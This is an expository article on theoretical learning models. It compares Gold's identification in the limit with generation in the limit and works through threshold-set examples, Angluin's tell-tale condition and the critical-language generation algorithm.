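# Generating from a language in the limit versus identifying it

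## What are identification and generation in the limit?

Identification in the limit and generation in the limit are two mathematical models of learning from examples. In both models, a learner receives the members of an unknown set one at a time, without end, and never receives examples of what lies outside the set. Computer scientists call such a set a language and its members strings, but the members can be any objects that can be put in a list, such as integers or the moves open to a player. The learner is also given a list of candidate languages, called the collection, that includes the unknown language. Identifying the language means naming the right candidate. Generating from it means producing members that have not yet appeared among the examples. "In the limit" means that the learner may make any finite number of errors before the errors stop for good.

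Generating from a language in the limit is much easier than identifying it. For most infinite collections of languages, even quite simple ones, no learner can identify the target. But a single algorithm can generate from every countable collection, meaning one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

E. Mark Gold introduced identification in a 1964 technical report and published the standard account in 1967, as *Language Identification in the Limit*. He was partly trying to explain how people learn a language from hearing correct sentences of it. His main result was that no learner can identify every regular language from positive data, meaning examples that all belong to the language. The regular languages, which are those that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise, are among the simplest infinite families in computer science. In *Inductive Inference of Formal Languages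 from Positive Data* (1980), Dana Angluin determined exactly which collections of languages a learner can identify, and they include few of the interesting ones. Gold's model nonetheless remained a popular formal account of learning until the 1980s, according to Shafer's Berkeley lecture notes, *Language Identification in the Limit* (2021). In that decade Leslie Valiant proposed PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, in which the learner need only be nearly right, with high probability.

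Large language models revived interest in the subject. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) kept Gold's rules and changed only the learner's output, which is a new string from the language instead of the language's name. Language models likewise have to write acceptable sentences but do not have to state the grammar. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem holds even when the examples arrive in the worst possible order, so it does not need the statistical regularities of text that are usually used to explain why language models work. They do not dispute that real systems exploit those regularities. The theorem also involves no neural network, and *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) classes their framework among the abstract, architecture-independent models, which analyse the task of generation itself. *On the Sample Complexity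 of Language Generation in the Limit with Noise* (November 2026) still starts from the contrast between identification and generation.

### The game

An adversary and a learner both know a collection of languages L_1, L_2, L_3, …, each an infinite subset of the same countable set of possible strings. The adversary secretly picks one language from the collection as the target, K, and shows the learner one string from K at each step. It may show the strings in any order and repeat them, but every string in K must eventually appear. An infinite sequence that follows these rules is called an enumeration of K. After t steps, the learner has seen a finite set of strings, S_t, and must give an answer before the next string arrives.

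The adversary is a way of requiring the learner to succeed on every order of examples, including the least helpful one. It need not represent anyone malicious.

The rule that every string must eventually appear matters because without it the adversary could pick the set of all integers and show only the even ones, and the learner would have no way to tell that "the even numbers" was wrong. Under the rule, a string's continued absence is some evidence that it isn't in the language, but this evidence is never conclusive at any particular step, because the adversary has no deadline. Gold also studied learners who see non-members, labelled as such, and they can identify far more. In the basic game, the learner sees only members and isn't told whether its answers are correct.

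Kleinberg and Mullainathan assume that the learner has access to the infinite list of infinite candidate languages through a black box that answers membership queries of the form "is string w in L_i?". With t such queries, the learner can check whether a candidate is consistent, meaning that it contains all t strings in the sample. The learner cannot query whether w is in the target language K, because it is not given K's index. It therefore gets information about K only from the adversary's examples.

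### The two conditions for success

The learner receives the same information in both versions of the game. The conditions for winning, as Kleinberg and Mullainathan set them out, are these:

- Identification: at each step t the learner outputs an index i. It succeeds if there is a finite step t* such that L_i = K at every step from t* on.
- Generation: at each step t the learner outputs a string. It succeeds if there is a finite step t* such that the string lies in K but not in S_t at every step from t* on.

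A learner identifies or generates from a collection if it succeeds for every K in the collection and every enumeration of K.

The same language may appear on the list twice, under two indices, and the identification condition above lets the learner switch between them forever. Gold's version also requires the index to stop changing, as Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) explain in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*. In generation, the learner may output the same string many times, as long as the adversary has not yet shown it. The adversary may also repeat examples, and *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) cites a proof that forbidding this does not change which collections allow generation.

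Gold allowed finite languages, but generation in the limit requires every language to be infinite. If K had only fifty strings, the adversary would eventually show all fifty, and the algorithm would have no correct string left to output. An identification algorithm could still name K correctly at that point. If K is infinite, it always has unseen strings, because S_t is finite at every step.

Generation is never harder than identification. A learner that can identify K can use membership queries to check possible strings one by one and output the first unseen string in its current guess, L_i. Once its guesses are correct, its outputs belong to K. A learner can also generate without ever settling on the correct guess, as a small example shows.

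### An example with integers

Let the strings be the integers. The collection contains the set Z of all integers and, for every integer i, the threshold set L_i = {i, i+1, i+2, …}. The collection is countable because its languages can be listed as Z, L_0, L_1, L_−1, L_2, L_−2 and so on. Kalavasis and colleagues use this collection to explain generation. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) use it for a proof about coverage in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, with the signs of the indices reversed.

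In this example, K is L_3 and the adversary begins with 7, 5, 9, 3, 12, 4. The generator always outputs the largest example so far plus one, and the identifier always guesses the threshold set starting at the smallest example so far.

| Step | Example | Generator's output | Identifier's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 8 (valid) | L_7 (wrong) |
| 2 | 5 | 8 (valid) | L_5 (wrong) |
| 3 | 9 | 10 (valid) | L_5 (wrong) |
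| 4 | 3 | 10 (valid) | L_3 (right) |
| 5 | 12 | 13 (valid) | L_3 (right) |
| 6 | 4 | 13 (valid) | L_3 (right) |

The generator is correct from the first step, whichever language in the collection is the target. Every candidate that contains 7, such as Z, L_7 or L_−500, also contains 8, so the generator can be correct without identifying K.

The identifier succeeds here and on any other threshold set, because the smallest member eventually appears. It fails on Z, where the smallest example keeps falling, the guess falls with it, and every guess is wrong. A learner that always guessed Z would succeed only on Z. Any finite sample from Z, with smallest member m, is also a possible sample from L_m and from every lower threshold set. No finite sample therefore distinguishes Z from all the threshold sets, and an argument in Gold's style uses this to prove that every rule, including any that switches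 between these two strategies, fails on some enumeration.

### When the errors stop

Success in the limit requires a step t* for each target and each enumeration, but the same t* need not work for all of them, as Charikar and Pabbaraju point out. The identifier in the table was right from step 4 only because the adversary happened to show 3 then. The adversary could first have shown 7 a million times, or every integer from 7 to a million in order, and the guess would have stayed at L_7.

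Generators can also be slow, though the threshold sets are too easy to show it. Another collection that Charikar and Pabbaraju use consists of Z together with, for each integer i, the set of all integers except i. Suppose a learner goes through the integers in the order 0, −1, 1, −2, 2, … and at each step outputs the next one that the adversary has not yet shown. If K is Z, it never errs. If K is everything except 1000, it errs exactly once, when it reaches 1000. Against an adversary who begins with 10,000, 10,001, 10,002 and so on, that happens at step 2001, so t* is 2002. If the missing integer were 5, t* would be 12. The order of examples matters too, because the learner skips integers the adversary has already shown and so can reach its one error sooner.

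This learner also cannot tell whether the error has already happened. Whatever new integer j it outputs, the set of all integers except j is a candidate that contains the entire sample, so j could be the error. The threshold generator can prove that each of its outputs is valid, but a learner for an arbitrary collection may not be able to. The identifier also cannot tell whether it has made its last error. Its guess at step 4 in the table is right, but the sample up to that point would be the same if 2 were going to appear at step 400. In general, a user who wanted to switch a generator on only after its last error would have no way to know when to do so.

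### Generators that output a set

In the original game, the learner outputs one string per step, which does not show how much of K it could produce. A learner that outputs 10 at step 4 might be able to go on to produce all of K, or very little of it. Charikar and Pabbaraju therefore imagine stopping the examples at step t and leaving the learner in a "generate-only" mode, in which it keeps producing strings based on the examples it has already seen. This is closer to how people use a language model, which has finished training before it answers them.

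Later work lets the learner output a whole set of strings G_t at each step. Kalavasis and colleagues require that, from some step on, G_t lie inside K and contain no string from the sample. Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues (2026), in *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory*, require G_t to be an infinite subset of K but allow it to include examples already shown. Removing the finite sample from a set that meets the second condition gives a set that meets the first and is still infinite. A generator may also output one of the candidates, L_i, as its set. This is like identification, except that L_i need only be contained in K rather than equal to it.

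In the threshold example, after seeing 7, 5, 9 and 3, a learner could output {10, 11, 12, …}, only the even numbers from 10 up, or all of L_3. All three sets are valid whatever K is, because every candidate that contains 3 also contains every integer above 3, but they cover very different amounts of K. L_3 covers all of K if K is L_3, but misses every integer below 3 if K is Z. In that second case, the learner can output a larger set each time a smaller example arrives, but at every step the set still misses infinitely many members of K. Outputting Z would cover every integer, but would include infinitely many invalid strings whenever K is a threshold set.

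## Why is identification impossible from positive examples alone?

A learner can guess wrongly in two ways, but positive examples reveal only one of them. If the guess lacks a string in K, the adversary must eventually show that string, and the learner then knows that the guess is wrong. But if the guess contains all of K and other strings too, an error called overgeneralisation, every example agrees with it because the strings that would reveal the error lie outside K.

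The most obvious learner, which goes down the list and guesses the first consistent candidate, fails because it overgeneralises. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that it gets stuck whenever a proper superset of K comes before K. If the threshold collection is listed as Z, L_0, L_1, L_−1 and so on, the learner guesses Z at every step, whatever the target is. Moving Z further down the list doesn't help, because infinitely many threshold sets still come after it, and the learner can never get past Z to reach them.

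The cautious alternative is to guess the smallest threshold set that fits the examples, but this fails when K is Z. A successful learner would need a rule for when to switch from guessing threshold sets to guessing Z, and Gold's theorem implies that no such rule exists.

### The adversary's strategy

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove the theorem for the collection of all infinite arithmetic progressions of integers, both those with a first term, such as 5, 8, 11, …, and those that run in both directions. Their adversary uses only the progressions with difference 1, which are the threshold sets and Z. Suppose that some learner could identify all of these. The adversary then works in stages:

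- Stage 0: it shows 0, 1, 2, 3, … in order until the learner guesses L_0. The learner must do so eventually. Otherwise the adversary would keep counting forever, and the learner would have failed on an enumeration of L_0.
- Stage 1: it shows −1, which refutes L_0, and then resumes counting upwards from where it stopped, until the learner guesses L_−1. The learner must do this too, because the examples so far and the rest of the count together make up an enumeration of L_−1.
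- Stage s, for every later s: it shows −s, resumes the count, and waits for the learner to guess L_−s.

At the end of stage s, the adversary has shown exactly the integers from −s up to some limit. Both ends of this range move outwards forever, so every integer eventually appears and the target is Z. But the learner wrongly guesses L_−s in each stage s, so there is no step after which all its guesses are right.

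For example, the strategy can be applied to a learner that guesses Z by default but guesses L_m, where m is the smallest example so far, whenever the last three examples have all failed to lower m. This learner succeeds on every threshold set, because the set's smallest member eventually appears, and after three more examples its guess stays correct.

| Stage | Steps | Examples | Learner's guesses |
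|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–4 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | Z, Z, Z, L_0 |
| 1 | 5–8 | −1, 4, 5, 6 | Z, Z, Z, L_−1 |
| 2 | 9–12 | −2, 7, 8, 9 | Z, Z, Z, L_−2 |

The learner is right three times out of four but never stops making errors. If Z were enumerated in an order such as 0, −1, 1, −2, 2, …, the learner would make no errors.

Waiting for more examples does not help the learner. If it waits for a thousand instead of three, each stage lasts 1,001 steps. If it doubles the wait every time the smallest example falls, its errors become rarer but never end. If it settles on Z for good during some stage s, the adversary stays in that stage forever, the target is L_−s, and every later guess is wrong.

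The adversary seems to choose K during the game, although the rules require it to choose at the start. This is allowed because the learner is a fixed rule, so the examples determine all its guesses. The theorem only requires that there be a target language and an enumeration of it on which the learner fails. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) explains that "watching the learner" is a metaphor for finding that language and enumeration.

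### What the argument assumes

The proof treats the learner as an arbitrary function from finite sequences of examples to guesses, so it applies even to a learner that has perfect memory and can solve problems no computer can. Kleinberg and Mullainathan stress this because it means the contrast with generation doesn't depend on computing power.

Johnson shows that the proof also works beyond the integers, for any collection that contains an infinite chain of languages, each a proper subset of the next, and the union of the whole chain. In the threshold collection, the chain is L_0, L_−1, L_−2, … and the union is Z. Without Z, the threshold sets are identifiable, so adding one language to a collection can make identification impossible.

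Gold's own theorem covers every collection that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite one. This includes the regular languages and any larger family, such as the context-free languages, which programming-language grammars typically describe. The regular languages still can't be identified from positive examples if the finite ones are left out, as the generation problem requires. For each n, the strings of a's and b's with at most n b's form an infinite regular language. Each of these languages is contained in the next, and their union, the set of all strings of a's and b's, is also regular.

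The complexity of an individual language is irrelevant to whether a learner can identify it. If the collection contains only one language, however complex, a learner that always names it succeeds. One example is enough even in an infinite collection, provided no two languages share a string. Johnson wrote partly to correct cognitive scientists who had misread the theorem, such as Terrence Deacon, who had attributed the difficulty to the structural complexity of grammars.

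The theorem also applies to learners with preferences or limited memory, because they are still functions from examples to guesses. A child's sensible preferences therefore do not avoid the problem. Learning could be easier for a child if the set of possible human languages were restricted and contained no troublesome chain, but the theorem does not settle whether human languages are restricted in this way.

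### Angluin's condition

An infinite chain with its union is enough to prevent identification, but it isn't necessary. No learner can identify the earlier collection of Z and, for each integer i, the set of all integers except i. Yet this collection has no infinite chain, because none of the smaller sets contains another.

A collection of languages can be identified in the limit from positive examples exactly when it satisfies Angluin's condition. The condition requires every language L in the collection to have a finite subset T, called a tell-tale, such that no language in the collection both contains T and is a proper subset of L. Once all of T has appeared among the examples, L cannot be an overgeneralisation, because the true language K contains T and so cannot be a proper subset of L.

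The threshold set L_3 has the tell-tale {3}, because no smaller threshold set contains 3. Z has no tell-tale, because every finite set of integers also lies inside some threshold set. The condition requires a tell-tale for every language in the collection, so the threshold collection fails because of Z alone. Z also has no tell-tale in the collection of sets with one integer missing, because for any finite set T there is an integer i outside T, and the set of all integers except i contains T.

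To see why the condition is sufficient, consider a learner that guesses the first consistent candidate whose tell-tale has appeared in full. K meets both requirements from some step on. Only finitely many candidates come before K on the list, and each one that differs from K eventually drops out for good or never qualifies at all:

- If the candidate lacks some string of K, that string eventually appears and makes the candidate inconsistent.
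- If the candidate is a proper superset of K, its tell-tale includes a string outside K, which never appears.

The learner therefore settles on K. To run on a computer, the learner also needs a way to list the tell-tale of each candidate. Membership queries alone may not provide one, so *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) includes a procedure for listing tell-tales in its statement of the condition.

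A more general version of the adversary's strategy shows that the condition is also necessary. If L has no tell-tale, then for any finite sample from L, some smaller candidate contains that sample. The adversary shows strings of the smaller candidate until the learner guesses it, then adds the next missing string of L and repeats with another smaller candidate. Every string of L eventually appears, and the learner is wrong at every stage. A generator that must produce every unseen string of K faces essentially the same obstacle.

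Every finite collection of languages satisfies the tell-tale condition. To build a tell-tale for a language L, pick one string of L from outside each candidate that is a proper subset of L, which takes only finitely many strings. The learner may still have to wait a long time. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the example of two candidates, the set of all strings and the set of even-length strings. The learner can guess the even-length set until an odd-length string appears and then switch, changing its guess at most once. But no fixed number of examples guarantees a correct guess, because the adversary can show any number of even-length strings before the first odd-length one.

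Some infinite collections can also be identified from positive examples, including Angluin's pattern languages. A pattern is a string of letters and variables, such as 1x0x. Its language is the set of strings formed by replacing each variable with a non-empty string, using the same replacement wherever that variable occurs. For example, replacing x with 01 gives 101001. A pattern cannot be longer than the strings it produces, so each string belongs to only finitely many pattern languages. After one example, the learner therefore has only finitely many languages left to consider.

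### Random examples

The adversary presents examples in the least helpful order possible. In some other learning problems, drawing the examples at random instead can help. Kalavasis and colleagues give the example of classifying real numbers as above or below an unknown threshold. An adversary who chooses the numbers can force errors without end, but a learner can do well on random ones.

In the random version of identification, each example is an independent draw from a fixed distribution unknown to the learner. The distribution gives positive probability to exactly the strings in K. With probability 1, the draws eventually include every member of K, so a learner that can identify K from every enumeration can also identify it from random draws. Angluin proved in 1988 that random examples do not make any further collections identifiable. If a collection does not satisfy her condition, then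 for every learner there is a target and a distribution for which the learner has at least a 1/3 chance of never settling on a correct index.

In the threshold collection, examples drawn at random from a distribution can mislead a learner just as an adversary's examples would. Suppose the non-negative integers have almost all the probability, −1 has very little, −2 far less, and so on. A learner that is good at identifying threshold sets will probably guess L_0 long before −1 appears, and then L_−1 long before −2 does. How small these probabilities must be depends on how many examples the learner needs before it makes each guess, so the distribution has to be chosen for the particular learner.

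Angluin's result does not rule out a learner that is always right but never settles because it keeps switching between several indices of K. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1/3, the learner names a wrong language infinitely often. Their proof replaces each guess with the earliest candidate that agrees with it on the first n possible strings, where n is the number of examples so far. Once n is large enough, every correct guess is replaced by the same index. If a learner named a wrong language infinitely often with probability below 1/3, this replacement would therefore turn it into one that settles on a correct index often enough to contradict Angluin's result.

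A learner can make infinitely many errors even if its probability of error shrinks to zero. If the chance of error at step n were 1/n, independently at each step, the learner would almost surely never stop making errors, though an error at any given late step would be unlikely. Kalavasis and colleagues show that no learner can guarantee even a probability of error that shrinks to zero. For every learner, some distribution makes the probability of a wrong guess keep returning to 1/2 or above, or arbitrarily close to 1/2.

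The proof is by contradiction. If the error probability eventually stayed below 1/2 by some fixed margin on every distribution, the learner could divide its n examples into about n/log n batches, make a guess from each and take a majority vote. The vote would be wrong so rarely that, with probability 1, it would make only finitely many errors, contradicting the earlier result. But for collections that satisfy Angluin's condition, some learner's error probability falls almost exponentially with the number of examples.

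Random examples do help if the learner knows something about the distribution. Kapur and Bilardi (1992), in *Language Learning from Stochastic Input*, describe a learner that can compute a lower bound on the probability of each string in each language. A string's absence then becomes measurable evidence that the language doesn't contain it. If −1 has a probability of at least 1/100 in every language that contains it, the chance that 1,000 draws from such a language all miss it is less than 1 in 20,000. In Angluin's version, the learner has no such bound, so a missing string may just be very rare.

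### Labelled examples

Gold also considered a game in which the adversary shows every possible string and truthfully labels each one as inside or outside K. Here a learner can identify every countable collection using the simple procedure that failed at the start of this section, guessing the first candidate on the list that agrees with all the labels so far. Each candidate before K on the list that differs from K does so on at least one string, and the label on that string eliminates it permanently. There are only finitely many such candidates, and no label eliminates K, so the learner eventually settles on K.

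Take K = L_3 and the list Z, L_0, L_1, L_−1, L_2, L_−2, L_3, …. All six candidates before L_3 contain 2, and L_3 does not, so the learner's guess is correct from the step at which 2 appears with the label "outside". It cannot be correct earlier, because L_2 comes before L_3 in the list and differs from it only on the number 2.

Labels also remove the difficulty when examples are sampled at random. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that, for any countable collection, a learner given random labelled examples can make its probability of error fall exponentially. Negative examples can also help generators cover more of K without producing invalid outputs.

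## How can a learner generate valid strings without identifying the language?

*Language Generation in the Limit* proves that one algorithm, using only membership queries, generates in the limit from every countable collection of infinite languages. Kleinberg and Mullainathan arrive at this algorithm through two simpler strategies that fail. The first is to output only strings that every remaining candidate language contains, but the learner may run out of them. The second is to work through the candidates in order, but the learner may get stuck on one that is larger than the true language.

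### Strings that every candidate contains

A cautious learner could output only strings that belong to every candidate language consistent with the sample. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call the intersection of these candidates the closure of the sample. The true language K is always one of the candidates, so it contains the closure, and any new string in the closure is a valid output. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to seeing a few points from a hidden convex shape. Every point in the points' convex hull must belong to the shape, even though the points don't determine what the shape is.

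The threshold generator described earlier, which outputs the largest example plus one, works this way. After the single example 7, the closure is {7, 8, 9, …}.

Closure also works for the arithmetic progressions that Kleinberg and Mullainathan used to prove that identification is impossible. If the learner has seen 8 and 14, the difference between consecutive terms of K must divide 6, so K contains 20, 26, 32 and so on. The learner can output these numbers without knowing whether the difference is 1, 2, 3 or 6, or whether the progression has a first term.

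For a finite collection, closure is all a learner needs once it has seen enough examples. For an infinite collection, the closure may contain nothing new. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show this with the collection of all languages formed by adding a finite set of integers to a progression that has a first term. For any integer j outside the sample, the sample together with j+1, j+2, j+3, … is a consistent candidate that does not contain j. So no new integer belongs to every consistent candidate, however many examples the learner has seen. The same is true of the earlier collection of Z and the sets with one integer missing.

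A learner can still generate from the progressions with finite sets added. It takes the two largest examples so far, i < j, and outputs j + (j − i). Suppose K is the positive multiples of 5 together with 1 and 103. If the two largest examples are 10 and 103, the output is 196, which is invalid. But once the adversary has shown two multiples of 5 above 103, the two largest examples are multiples of 5 from then on, and so is the output.

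This learner succeeds by outputting integers that some consistent candidates lack, so it has no proof that any given output is valid. A learner for arbitrary collections must also output strings without such proof, but the trick with the two largest examples works only for this collection, so the general algorithm needs a rule for choosing which candidates to rely on.

### Trying the candidates in order

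A learner could instead generate from L_1 until an example contradicts it, then from L_2, and so on. K has some finite position in the list, so there are only finitely many candidates to get through before it. But as with identification, the learner never gets past a candidate that properly contains K. Suppose the list is:

- L_1: all positive integers
- L_2: the even numbers
- L_3: the multiples of 3
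- L_4: the multiples of 4
- L_5: the multiples of 8

If K is L_2, every example is even and none contradicts L_1. A learner that keeps L_1 as its candidate and outputs the smallest unseen member of L_1 will output 1 at every step, which is always wrong.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that this problem can't have an easy fix, because if the strategy worked as described, it would also identify K. They still use the fact that K has a finite position in the list, but their learner has to keep moving down the list, past candidates that no example will ever rule out and sometimes past K itself.

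### Critical languages

If one consistent candidate is contained in another, it is safer to generate from the smaller one, because all of its strings also belong to the larger one. This suggests looking for a consistent candidate that contains no smaller consistent candidate, but there may not be one. For example, let D_n be the set that contains 0 and every integer from n up, for n = 1, 2, 3, …. When the learner has seen only 0, all these sets are consistent, and each contains the next.

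Kleinberg and Mullainathan avoid this difficulty by comparing each candidate only with the ones before it. A candidate is critical at step t if it is consistent with the sample and is contained in every consistent candidate before it in the list. The first consistent candidate is always critical, because no consistent candidate comes before it.

At step t, the learner considers only the first t candidates. It finds the critical ones among them, picks the one furthest down the list, and outputs that candidate's first unseen string in a fixed ordering of all possible strings. If none of the first t candidates is consistent, it outputs an arbitrary string.

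For the sets D_1, D_2, D_3, …, a learner that has seen only 0 by step t picks D_t and outputs t. If K is D_50, the output is valid from step 50 on, even if the adversary has shown only 0.

The proof that this rule always works has three steps. Let z be the position at which K first appears in the list.

**K eventually becomes critical and remains so.** Each of the z − 1 candidates before K either contains all of K or lacks some string of K. If a candidate lacks a string of K, the adversary must eventually show that string, which makes the candidate inconsistent. There are only finitely many such candidates, so all of them are inconsistent by some step t⁺. Every consistent candidate before K then contains K, so K is critical. Later examples can't change this, because they can only make more candidates inconsistent, and K is always consistent.

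**The critical languages are nested.** If L_i and L_j are both critical and i comes before j, then L_i is a consistent candidate that precedes L_j. By definition, L_j is contained in L_i.

**The learner's choice is eventually contained in K.** Let t* be the larger of z and t⁺. From step t* on, K is among the first t candidates and is critical. The learner picks the critical language furthest down the list, so it picks either K or a critical language after K. Critical languages are nested, so a later one is contained in K. The chosen language is infinite, so it has an unseen string, which is a valid output because it is also in K.

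The supersets of K that come before it may stay consistent forever, but they do no harm, because the learner picks a language further down the list. A candidate after K may also be consistent and contain strings outside K. But once the search includes K, the learner never picks such a candidate, because a critical language after K must be contained in K. None of this requires the learner to know z or t⁺.

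The learner considers only the first t candidates because the whole list may contain infinitely many critical languages, with no last one to pick. Any other limit would also work if it grows without bound, since it would then eventually pass z.

This proof implies, as Kalavasis and colleagues make explicit, that each target K has a finite set of strings that guarantees success. The set is determined by K and the order of the list. For each earlier candidate that does not contain K, it includes one string of K that the candidate lacks. Once the sample contains this set and has at least z strings, every output is valid, regardless of what else the adversary has shown. But the adversary can delay those strings arbitrarily long, so the set does not limit the number of steps.

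### A worked run

Suppose K is L_2, the even numbers, from the list of five languages above. The adversary shows 8, 16, 24, 32, 40, 4 and 2.

| Step | Example | Critical languages among the first t | Learner generates from | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | L_1 | all positive integers | 1 (invalid) |
| 2 | 16 | L_1, L_2 | even numbers | 2 (valid) |
| 3 | 24 | L_1, L_2 | even numbers | 2 (valid) |
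| 4 | 32 | L_1, L_2, L_4 | multiples of 4 | 4 (valid) |
| 5 | 40 | L_1, L_2, L_4, L_5 | multiples of 8 | 48 (valid) |
| 6 | 4 | L_1, L_2, L_4 | multiples of 4 | 12 (valid) |
| 7 | 2 | L_1, L_2 | even numbers | 6 (valid) |

The learner makes an error at step 1 because it is considering only L_1. At step 2 it also considers L_2, which is already critical, and it makes no errors after that. L_3 is never critical, because 8 is not a multiple of 3.

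At steps 4 and 5, the learner narrows its range to the multiples of 4 and then to the multiples of 8, which are only a quarter of K. The examples so far give it no reason to go back. When 4 appears, L_5 becomes inconsistent and the learner returns to the multiples of 4. When 2 appears, it returns to the even numbers and stays there. L_1 is critical at every step and no example rules it out, but the learner never generates from it after step 1.

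Errors can last much longer on the same list. Suppose that K is L_4, the multiples of 4, and the adversary begins with 12, 24, 36 and further multiples of 12. L_3 is consistent with all of these but doesn't contain L_4, so L_4 is not critical. L_3 is not critical either, because it contains odd numbers and L_2 does not. The learner therefore outputs 1 at step 1 and 2 at every later step, both of which are invalid. The errors stop when the adversary shows a multiple of 4 that is not a multiple of 3, such as 8, which rules out L_3 and makes L_4 critical.

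The order of the list matters too. If it were reversed, the learner in the table would start with the multiples of 8 and output 16, 24, 32, 40, 48, 12 and 6, with no errors. But for the threshold collection, no ordering puts every language before all its supersets.

This run shows how the algorithm works, but only an infinite collection of languages can show the gap between generation and identification. Any finite collection can be identified in the limit, and the learner in this run does settle on K.

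### The adversary that defeats every identifier

The adversary in Gold's argument can play against the new algorithm using the threshold collection, listed as Z, L_0, L_1, L_−1, L_2, L_−2, …. As before, it shows 0, 1, 2, 3, then −1, 4, 5, 6, then −2, 7, 8, 9, and so on, so the target is Z. The learner numbers the integers in the order 0, −1, 1, −2, 2, ….

At step 1, the learner considers only Z and outputs −1. At step 2, it also considers L_0, which is critical because it is consistent and contained in Z. The learner generates from L_0 until −1 appears, which rules out L_0. It then moves to L_−1, and to L_−2 when −2 appears. Its first twelve outputs are −1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9 and 10, which are all valid.

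From step 2 on, the learner always generates from the smallest threshold set that fits the examples. None of these sets equals K = Z, and the adversary can keep the learner choosing wrong sets forever. But every threshold set is contained in Z, so all the strings the learner generates are valid. If the adversary had stopped at −2 and made L_−2 the target, the learner would have been generating from exactly the right language. An identifier has to decide when to stop choosing threshold sets and guess Z, but a generator never does.

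In *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025), Kleinberg and Wei observe that the algorithm picks K only finitely many times on many basic instances. In this run it picks K once, at step 1.

Kleinberg and Wei stress that, except in easy cases like the threshold sets, the learner never finds out when its chosen language has become a subset of K, so it has to keep moving down the list. In *Trade-Offs Between Hallucinations and Mode Collapse in Language Generation*, Velegkas derives this uncertainty from the more general result that no generator that works for every countable collection can always stop changing the set it generates from. A learner that knew it was generating correctly could stop changing that set.

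### How narrow the outputs can become

In the run with the even numbers, the learner eventually recovers the range it gave up, but in an infinite collection it may keep narrowing its range forever. Suppose the first language in the list is the set of all positive integers, which is also the target. The list then has a language A_n for each n = 1, 2, 3, …, made up of the integers from 1 to n and all positive multiples of 2^n. For example, A_3 is {1, 2, 3, 8, 16, 24, …}.

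The adversary shows 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, and so on. Once it has shown the integers from 1 to s, for any s ≥ 2, the learner generates from A_s. A_s is consistent and is contained in every earlier consistent language. Every later language contains s + 1, which A_s lacks, so none of them is critical. The first unseen member of A_s is 2^s, so the learner outputs 2, 2, 4, 4, 8, 8, 16, 16, ….

All these outputs are valid, which is all the theorem requires. But the learner produces only powers of two, a vanishing share of the positive integers, even though the target is the first language on its list and has never been ruled out. When the adversary shows 3, A_2 becomes inconsistent, but by then the even sparser A_3 is available.

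Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare the algorithm's two phases to two failures of generative models. Early on, the algorithm generates too broadly and may produce strings that belong to a consistent candidate but not to K, which resembles hallucination. Later, it may generate only from a narrow part of K, which resembles mode collapse, where a model produces only a small part of the range it should. Their paper left open whether a generator can avoid this trade-off.

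### Replacing subset tests with membership queries

To find the critical languages, the learner has to test whether one infinite language is contained in another. An algorithm can do this for some collections, such as the regular languages, but no algorithm can do it for every pair of context-free grammars. Membership queries alone are not enough in general, because after any finite number of them, there may still be an unchecked string that belongs to the first language but not the second.

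Kleinberg and Mullainathan therefore compare only finite parts of the languages. They number all possible strings u_1, u_2, u_3, … and write L[m] for the members of L among the first m strings. A candidate L_n is (t, m)-critical if it is consistent with the sample at step t and L_n[m] is contained in L_i[m] for every earlier consistent candidate L_i. Comparing two candidates up to m takes at most 2m membership queries.

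At step t, the learner starts with a value of m that covers all the examples so far and is at least as large as the final value from the previous step. It then repeats the following procedure:

1. Increase m by 1.
2. Find the (t, m)-critical languages among the first t candidates and pick the one furthest down the list.
3. If that language has an unseen string among u_1, …, u_m, output the first such string and end the step. Otherwise, return to 1.

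The search always ends. Increasing m can show that a candidate isn't contained in an earlier one, but it can't reverse that result. So as m grows, the learner's choice can only move toward the start of the list, at most t − 1 times. After the last move, the learner is searching a single infinite language, so it eventually finds an unseen string.

The outputs are eventually valid for almost the same reason as before. From step t⁺ on, K is contained in every consistent candidate that precedes it, so K is (t, m)-critical for every m. Once t has also reached z, the learner picks either K or a language L_n after K for which L_n[m] is contained in K[m]. The output is a string from the chosen language among the first m strings, so it belongs to K even if L_n contains strings after u_m that are not in K.

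On the list of five languages, this version produces the same seven outputs as before. To see how the finite comparisons work, suppose instead that L_5 is the multiples of 8 together with the number 45. At step 5, the learner first compares the candidates up to 41. In that range L_5 looks like a subset of L_4, but the adversary has already shown all of L_5's members there, which are 8, 16, 24, 32 and 40. The learner increases m until it reaches 45, which belongs to L_5 but not to L_4, so it drops L_5, returns to L_4 and outputs 4.

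If the added number were 49 instead, the learner would reach 48 first and output it, without discovering that L_5 contains an odd number. L_5 would not be a subset of K, but the output would still be valid.

The learner makes finitely many queries at each step, but the proof gives no fixed limit on the number. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also adapt the algorithm to complete a given prompt, if every candidate language contains arbitrarily long continuations of it.

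Li and Zhang (2026), in *GenLimitLib*, wrote both versions of the proof in Lean, a programming language that let a computer verify each step. The version with subset tests takes about 330 lines beyond the library's shared definitions. Its only assumptions about the languages are that they are infinite and come in a numbered list. The second version's only added assumption is that the learner can make membership queries.

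### Repairing closure instead

Charikar and Pabbaraju found a second algorithm that generates from every countable collection and stays closer to closure. Closure fails because the intersection of all the consistent candidates can be finite, so their learner leaves some candidates out. At step t, it goes through the first t candidates in order and keeps a running intersection, which starts as the set of all strings. It intersects this set with each consistent candidate, skipping any that would make the result finite. It then outputs an unseen string from the final intersection.

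The resulting intersection is always infinite, and it lies inside K as long as the learner has not skipped K. The learner eventually stops skipping K because the first z candidates, of which K is the last, form only finitely many groups, so the finite intersections of these groups have a maximum size. Once the sample contains more strings than this maximum, the intersection of K with the candidates already kept must be infinite, since they all contain the sample. The learner therefore adds K.

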